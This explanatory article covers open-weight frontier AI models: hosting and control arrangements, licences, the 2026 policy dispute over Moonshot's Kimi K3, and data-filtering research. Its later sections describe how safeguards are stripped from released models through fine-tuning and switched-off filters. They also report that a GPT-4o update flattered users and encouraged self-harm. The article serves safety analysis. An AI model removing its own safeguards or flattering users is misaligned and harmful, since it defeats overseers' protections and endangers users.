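# Are open-weight frontier AI models dangerous, and should companies control their own model weights and data?

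## What is an open-weight model, and what does holding the weights let you control?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is one example. The weights of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and customers can use the model only through a service. The difference matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. A developer cannot recall such a model's weights after publishing them, which is the main fear about open weights and also much of their appeal to the companies and governments that use AI.

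### Weights, training and running a model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. The finished model consists of a very large file of these numbers and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input into an output.

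Most of the expense is in pre-training, the first stage, when developers run a huge collection of text, pictures or sound through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as radiology images, to suit the model to a task or an organisation. It also changes the weights, but it costs far less. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that it takes hours on a single high-end chip with a method such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This estimate applies only to models small enough to fit on the chip.

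Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. A company's prompts can end up in the weights only if someone saves them and later trains the model on them.

A model is also only one part of the product people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the developer trained into them, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but not the filters, logs or account bans that the developer uses on its own service.

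### From a consumer app to a fully open model

A company or ministry that wants to use AI can choose among at least six arrangements, which give it progressively more control. In a consumer app, the user types and the developer handles everything else. A paid programming interface (API) lets the customer's own software send requests to the same kind of model, which still runs on the developer's or a partner's machines. Some closed models are available in a private cloud. A bank, for instance, can use one inside its own isolated account at a cloud company, under a contract that may keep the developer from seeing the prompts, but it never receives the weights file.

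An organisation can pay a third party to run an open-weight model, or it can self-host, which means running the model on hardware that it owns or rents and controls. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the training data and training code as well as the weights.

| Arrangement | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it | Who can monitor its use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
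| Consumer app | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Paid API to a closed model | The developer or its cloud partner, within the contract | The developer; the customer can sometimes fine-tune a version that stays on the supplier's servers | The developer | The developer or its partner |
| Closed model in a private cloud | The customer; the cloud company and the developer as far as contract and set-up allow | The developer; sometimes the customer, through a fine-tuning service | The developer or the cloud company | The customer, and the others as far as the contract allows |
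| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | The host; the customer if the host offers fine-tuning | The host, though the customer can take the same model elsewhere | The host |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The organisation | The organisation | Nobody, for a copy already on its disks; a landlord can still take back rented machines | The organisation alone |
| Fully open model, self-hosted | The organisation | The organisation, which can also rebuild the model from its data if it can afford the computing | As above | The organisation alone |

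People who say that open-weight models keep data private usually mean self-hosted ones. An open-weight model at a third-party host gives the customer about as much privacy as a closed model, because the prompts still go to someone else's computer. But the customer can switch hosts if that one raises its prices or shuts down, because another host can serve identical weights.

The developer's control changes just as much along this range. Providers of closed models keep full control over how customers use their models, so they have a strong incentive to invest in guardrails, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), an essay that otherwise argues for open release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can watch for unusual activity, limit how fast anyone uses it, cut off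 a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

The word "open" has no settled meaning. Newspapers and companies often call Kimi K3 or Meta's Llama "open source", although neither developer published its training data. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, uses "fully open" for any model under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, whether or not the data are public. OLMo, from the American institute AI2, is fully open in the table's stricter sense, because AI2 released the weights together with the data, code and evaluation methods. Kimi K3 falls between a weights-only release and a fully open one. Moonshot published some of its infrastructure software and described how it collected its training data, but it did not release the datasets, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*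 points out. Without the data, the holder of the weights cannot check what the model learned from, look for bias at the source or judge the risk of a copyright claim. AI Central reports that most businesses that run open-weight models accept this because they only need to run and adapt the model. The missing data can be an obstacle in healthcare, finance and defence.

### Four things that "control" can mean

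A chief executive who says a company should control its own AI may mean the base weights, the fine-tuned weights, the data or the machines. An organisation can have some of these without the others.

An organisation that holds the base weights has a copy of the model as its developer released it, and can keep running that version for as long as it likes, even if the developer later changes its prices, its policies or the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this stability among the main benefits of hosting a model locally. The same permanence worries critics. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the research group Concordia AI wrote with the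 Chinese developer Z.ai, describes release as irreversible, since a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Permanence also has a drawback for users, who have to notice and install any fix themselves, whereas a closed provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

Fine-tuned weights are a separate asset, and often the one into which a company has put the most of its own knowledge. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model through an API supplies the examples and pays for the new weights, but these normally stay on the supplier's servers and stop working when the supplier retires the base model. Suppliers have begun to sell deeper customisation, such as Amazon's Nova Forge, which lets customers mix their own data into the training of Nova models at an early stage (Amazon, 2025). How much control the customer has over the resulting model depends on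 whether the contract lets it take the weights away. An organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model needs no such permission, because it has both the original file and its own changes to it.

The data are the prompts, the outputs and the corrections that staff make. Corrections deserve more attention than they get, because when a lawyer rewrites a model's draft contract, the draft and the rewrite together make a training example that is hard to buy. Whoever operates the machine that runs the model can record all of this data. Holding a copy of the weights therefore does not protect the data if staff use the model through somebody else's service. A closed supplier can promise by contract not to store the data or train on it, but the customer then relies on that promise and on its own ability to enforce it.

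Control also depends on the hardware and the legal jurisdiction. Weights are useless without chips to run them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on an organisation's own machines, from self-hosting in the wider sense, which includes renting machines from a cloud company. For example, a German hospital that runs an open-weight model on servers rented from an American firm has the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and day-to-day control of its patients' data, but it still depends on a firm that is subject to American courts and regulators. The hospital can move its files to another provider, which a customer of a closed model cannot do, but the move takes time and requires another provider with spare chips.

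### Licences and distillation

A licence is the legal permission that comes with the download. The most permissive ones, Apache 2.0 and MIT, let anyone use, change and sell the model and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's recent models all carry Apache 2.0, and Z.ai's GLM-5 carries MIT, according to AI Central. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025 was close to MIT, adding only a requirement that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Its K3 licence is stricter. A business that sells access to language models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt. The threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform that resells models will need a deal with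 Moonshot, according to Interconnected. Moonshot attached the same two conditions to its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A customer's rights can therefore depend on where it gets the model. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models on its platform, forbids customers to use the models or their outputs to build a competing model. Someone who downloads K3 from Hugging Face accepts no such ban. Licences also bind only people who care about them, so they work reasonably well for collecting payment from a company like Amazon but poorly for stopping criminals. Meta's terms for its open-weight models prohibited military uses, but people allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites this case to show how little practical security legal terms offer once weights are public.

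Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers and gains part of its ability at a small fraction of the original cost. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to improve other models this way. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for one such round of fine-tuning, excluding pre-training. Distillation reduces the difference between open and closed models, because the student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling closed models without permission. When the teacher is an open-weight model running on the student developer's own machines, no supplier can notice the traffic or block the account.

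### Who publishes weights, and who can run them

Several of the main companies releasing open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since early November, ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The French company Mistral also releases open-weight models. In the United States, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open weights since 2019, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

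Companies decide whether to publish weights one model at a time. OpenAI keeps its GPT-6 models closed. Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not Gemini, and Amazon sells its Nova models as a service. Meta did more than any other firm to popularise open weights with Llama, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. An organisation that builds on open weights can keep the model it has, but the developer has no obligation to release the weights of later models.

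The download is usually free, as Fortune (2026) notes, but the computing needed to run the model is not, and the largest models need a great deal of it. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Moonshot publishes K3 mostly in a 4-bit format, with some parts at higher precision, so the file is about 1.56 terabytes.

All of that has to be loaded into the chips' fast memory. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, or experts, so each step uses about 103 billion weights. This reduces calculation but not memory use. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains that every expert has to stay loaded because the next token may need different ones. AMD fitted K3 onto a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gibibytes of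 memory each. The weights took up about 191 gibibytes per chip, and AMD estimated that one conversation of a million tokens would take up about 14 more. Its test showed that the model ran and answered correctly at much shorter lengths, but did not measure speed.

Serving a whole workforce takes more hardware. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum on Nvidia hardware and advises several machines for real production traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. The model can also run on older equipment. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. At the roughly $32,000 per H200 that Solaiman and colleagues quoted in early 2025, those sixteen chips would cost about half a million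 dollars, before the servers, networking and electricity.

Many organisations will rent machines or use a host to run a model of this size, which will give them less control than the word "open" suggests. The cost also constrains attackers. Tse and colleagues argue that the compute and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. That argument is reasonable for K3 but less reassuring about open weights in general, because an attacker without a server can choose a smaller model. As early as 2025, some of DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 were small enough to run on a personal computer.

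## What does each side of the 2026 dispute claim?

The argument about open weights is several years old. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to the closed Claude models, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*). The argument became a dispute over American policy in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and parts of the US government considered steering American companies away from Chinese models.

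### How the argument came to a head

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website or app. K3 also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a broader text leaderboard and cost roughly 40% less.

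Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. Unnamed sources described four earlier attempts. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, and had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies had considered an official warning, and the White House had considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four, but some of them had since left. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley.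 Now the startups are fighting back*.

The administration publicly backed open weights and attacked Moonshot. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused the company of copying Fable through covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the alleged misconduct consisted of fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, neither of which depends on whether a model's weights are open.

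Startups made the first organised protest. On July 22 the newly formed Little Tech Association, speaking for almost 200 companies, wrote to President Trump and several officials to ask for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Its members also wanted strong American open-weight models and continued access to the foreign ones already in circulation, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They argued that a ban would not stop the Chinese models from spreading and would leave the American market to a few large suppliers. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would fail at once.

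Two days later much larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. The first version (Nvidia, 2026) lists 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and PPC Land reported a total of 77 around July 28. A later version (Microsoft, 2026) lists more than 270 organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

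### What the July 24 letter claims

The signatories point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and much of the US government's computing. They argue that American leadership in AI will depend more on how widely the technology spreads through factories, hospitals and schools than on who has the best model.

Supporters of open weights give three economic reasons for them. First, startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Second, open weights increase competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Third, customers can keep control of their data, adapt models to their needs, and avoid being locked into one provider or losing the knowledge they build up while using AI.

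On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let many more researchers examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards.

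The letter asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It treats distillation as a normal technique and would leave unlawful copying to targeted legal and commercial remedies. It never mentions China or Kimi K3, although possible curbs on Chinese models prompted it.

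The signatories do not want to abolish closed models either. On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants regulators to treat open models as useful for defence. The alliance also said in its announcement that the world needs both open and closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### What Amodei replied

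Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

He most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers whether anyone publishes the weights irrelevant to this danger, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

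Amodei's lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them after release. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them would not help, because likely attackers are seldom legitimate American businesses. He instead wants controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

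Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. But he also reads the letter as asserting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he rejects both claims. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

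The letter's wording is weaker than Amodei's summary of it. Its signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that open models broaden defensive capability, but not that defenders gain more than attackers. The two sides disagree more clearly about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, when they can still keep the weights private.

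Anthropic's published position is against banning open-weight models as a category, and Amodei also argues against barring American companies from using Chinese ones. Many people nevertheless came to believe that Anthropic wants a ban. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months, but Axios does not attribute any such proposal to Anthropic by name.

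People can still dispute what that position would mean in practice. In the body of his post, Amodei does not specify what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a mandatory test, and one obvious answer is to keep it off the internet. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls the statement ambiguous because it endorses only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In August, David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI and a prominent defender of open models, wrote more harshly that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", Fortune reported.

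### Positions that fit neither camp

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, goes further than Amodei on safety. In *AI #179 Part 2* he argues that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and cannot be made safe, because anyone with the weights can easily remove the restrictions. He allows that people may reasonably judge some releases worth the danger, and admits that he had expected open release to become seriously harmful at a lower level of capability. He thinks the analogy with open-source software mostly fails because many people can read program code and spot flaws, a benefit that a file of weights does not offer. Researchers who need to study a model's internals could get private access without a public release, though he notes that this still risks a leak.

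Mowshowitz also disputes that open release protects freedom. He argues that if dangerous models are already on everyone's computers, governments will have to control people's behaviour rather than the models, perhaps through mass surveillance. In his view, people would have been freer if the models had been withheld.

Alexander shares part of this forecast but is neutral about what to do. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but sees them as the only way for users to truly own an AI. He expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would leave some time to prepare. He also thinks that governments rarely act before a disaster but respond forcefully after a small one. He therefore expects criminals with open models to do limited damage before a crackdown, and thinks safety advocates would waste their political influence by demanding a ban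 now. He says the strongest objection is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a very large attack might come without a smaller one first as a warning. He adds that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral.

Dean Ball objects to open-weight models mainly on economic grounds. He advised the White House on AI policy and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, although the newsletter Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models. On July 17 he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), his reasoning is that open models speed up adoption about as well as closed ones do but slow progress at the frontier, because investors will not put billions into a training run if a free rival soon matches the result. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports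 that Ball thought a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. He also guessed that the administration would not need a ban, because agencies could create enough regulatory doubt to make regulated firms drop Chinese models. The AI Daily Brief presents this as a prediction and notes that Ball later clarified his position.

Others worry most about who would hold power if only a few companies controlled the best models. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a company that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He considers many frontier lab leaders thoughtful but thinks their good intentions cannot replace a system of governance. The programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous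 but considers open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a closed lab, during testing. A closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, so one insider could leak it, with the same result as an open release.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, denies that open models are inherently more dangerous than closed ones. It sees more danger in a government that favours one kind of model over the other, though it accepts that there may be valid questions about Chinese models in certain infrastructure.

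Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the letter, but its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, makes a different argument. Krikorian points out that a closed lab can cut off only its own customers, because that power comes from its API contract. He argues that the people Amodei fears were never customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* suggests otherwise, noting that labs already see attempted misuse in their closed models' usage data. Krikorian's larger concern is the software around a model, which determines what it can access, remember and do. A company could run an open model and still find it hard to leave the supplier of that software.

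### What each party stands to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake.

| Party | What it sells | Position in July 2026 | How that position could help its business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | Led the letter | More models in more places mean more buyers for its chips |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and business software | Signed | Customers can rent its machines to run open models |
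| Palantir | Software that organisations use to deploy AI on their own data | Signed | Its customers can choose among more models, and it depends less on any one lab |
| Replit and other startups | Products built on other companies' models | Signed one or both letters | Cheaper models and more freedom to adapt them |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Did not sign; opposed a ban and asked for mandatory testing | Tests that kept some open models off the market would remove cheap competitors |
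| OpenAI | Access to closed models, though it has released some smaller open ones | Signed | Less government say over which models companies may offer |

Nvidia has another reason to want many buyers. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are large Nvidia customers trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Users of open models could in time replace the two companies as Nvidia's main source of sales. The startups speak openly about prices. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that the whole industry would welcome this.

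OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the company keeps its best models closed and free rivals threaten its revenue. Forlini suggests the company fears that federal officials will decide which models can be released. It had to work closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, a few weeks after officials had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI simply had nothing to lose by signing. The Decoder mentions claims that the company still lobbies against open weights. A closed lab can also use an open release against its competitors. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the company's board that OpenAI publish a model about as capable as GPT-3. Willison quotes his reasoning that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to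 get funding.

Anthropic's interest is more direct. It and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios observed that a victory for open models could reduce their profit margins. Axios added that restrictions might hurt them too, by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. Krikorian finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments came just as models were getting cheap, though he does not call this evidence of a conspiracy. Amodei warned Congress in 2023, so his concern predates K3. But Anthropic was already selling closed models then, so the warning does not show whether he was motivated by conviction or commercial interest.

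These interests are a good reason to check each party's claims, but they do not make the claims false. Nvidia would profit if people believed that open models help defenders, whether or not they do, so its claim that they do is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's warning that wide access may favour attackers is weak evidence for the same reason. Logs of real attacks, or tests of how quickly defenders fix flaws, would be much better evidence. An interest can also affect which true facts a company publicises, so readers have reason to check for omissions as well as errors.

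Statements that go against a party's interest deserve somewhat more trust. The companies backing open weights admitted that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, though they had little to gain from saying so. Amodei argued against a ban that he conceded would protect Anthropic from competition.

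## Which protections are lost when weights are released, and what can replace them?

Because a closed provider runs the model itself, it can check who its customers are, filter their prompts and the model's answers, monitor use, ban accounts, update its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, each of these protections either disappears or depends on the goodwill of whoever holds a copy. The developer has to add any other protections it can before release, mainly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering training data has worked well in experiments on biological knowledge and less well for hacking.

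### What a provider can do only while it runs the model

A provider can check customers' identities and turn away those it does not trust, much as banks do. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes a strict version, in which Anthropic offers Mythos Preview, one of its best models at hacking, only to selected organisations for defensive work. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose its users like this. It could make people register before they download the file, but any of them could pass it on.

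Filters are separate programs that check each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block those that look dangerous. A developer can publish its filters together with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this can be very valuable, but that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filters off. Published filters are therefore useful to a company that wants to stop its own staff or customers from misusing a model, but they won't stop an attacker who runs their own copy.

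Monitoring matters because a single request often looks harmless. A provider that keeps logs can notice when one account asks for the parts of an attack over several days, and ban it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see such patterns unless people use its own service. A third-party host can monitor and ban its customers, but a banned customer can rent a machine elsewhere and run the same weights.

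Researchers also lose information when weights are released. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can easily track how far an open-weight model has spread or what people do with it, which makes it hard to weigh its harms against its benefits. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one whose provider reads its logs.

Tse and colleagues note that updated safeguards apply to a downloaded copy only if its owner installs them. Anyone who wants the weaker safeguards has a reason to keep the old file.

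Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Forkast points out that anyone can copy Kimi K3's weights to other sites or run them on machines with no network connection. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests both open and closed models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer's options for detecting misuse, controlling access and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently"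 at release.

The developer therefore makes an irreversible decision before seeing how the public will use the model. The developer may also underestimate what the model can do. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than its developer advertised.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model remain in the released weights, but testers find them easy to bypass or remove, and they hardly hindered AISI when it tested recent open-weight models for hacking ability. Organisations also routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, which can accidentally weaken safeguards even if the documents are harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences that developers add after pre-training and found that both quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary text. A hospital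 that fine-tunes a model on its own records should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if the original model passed them.

People already exploit these weaknesses. According to Casper and colleagues, they have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

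### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and later training tends to hide unwanted knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford therefore tested whether a model pre-trained without certain texts would still lack the knowledge in them after further training meant to add it.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how strictly they filtered that text. The filter had two stages. The first flagged every text that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was drawn from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology. More than 90% of the texts were not flagged and stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small language model classified the flagged texts as either worrying material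 or ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every flagged text, 8% to 9% of the total.

The team measured the result with a multiple-choice quiz on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original quiz, while random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

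On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general tests outside biology. The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, making 10,000 small updates to their weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences. Further training on ordinary text, which had broken the other defences, did not bring the missing knowledge back.

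These are the best results so far for any safeguard that survives release, but the models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much heavier filtering. A quiz tests factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. One developer's filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the details of the method seem to matter.

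A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the filtered ones answered about as well as the unfiltered one. They argue that the model adds little here, since a person who has found the passage can read it. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, where knowing what to look for is much of the work. Human experts find technical answers online more easily than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether the same holds for large models.

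The 10,000 steps are not a high barrier either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage thousands, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the computing might cost only tens of dollars. The training material may be harder to get. The quiz and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. It is still unknown how much such a collection would help an attacker.

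Filtering training data seems to keep specific knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost any text.

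### What Moonshot's data removal shows about filtering

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in a model about as large as any that developers release. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pre-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the ability to security-related text in the data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot then removed the security material from both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), which gives the fullest account.

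The comparison used Moonshot's own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%. The table adds Moonshot's scores that ITHome republished when the weights came out. It includes ExploitBench, which, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working exploit. A dash means these sources give no figure.

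| Model | Weights | Moonshot's own exploit test | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 33.3% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | Unreleased | 90.5% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | Open | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 85.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | – | 91.0% |
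| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score about 57 points above K3's, and the removal reversed only a sixth of that gain. Anyone can now download the resulting model, which still solves about four out of five of these tasks.

Moonshot's result is consistent with the biology experiments, because the conditions were much less favourable to filtering. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which was already fully trained and could solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than virology is, because repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding of code as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering. Moonshot's test also supplied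 the source code and a hint, so a model with strong general coding skills could work out much of the rest. To remove the remaining ability, Moonshot might have had to remove skills that its customers pay for.

The figures also describe the model as released. They do not measure how quickly someone could restore the missing nine and a half points by training the model on security material, the kind of test that made the biology results impressive.

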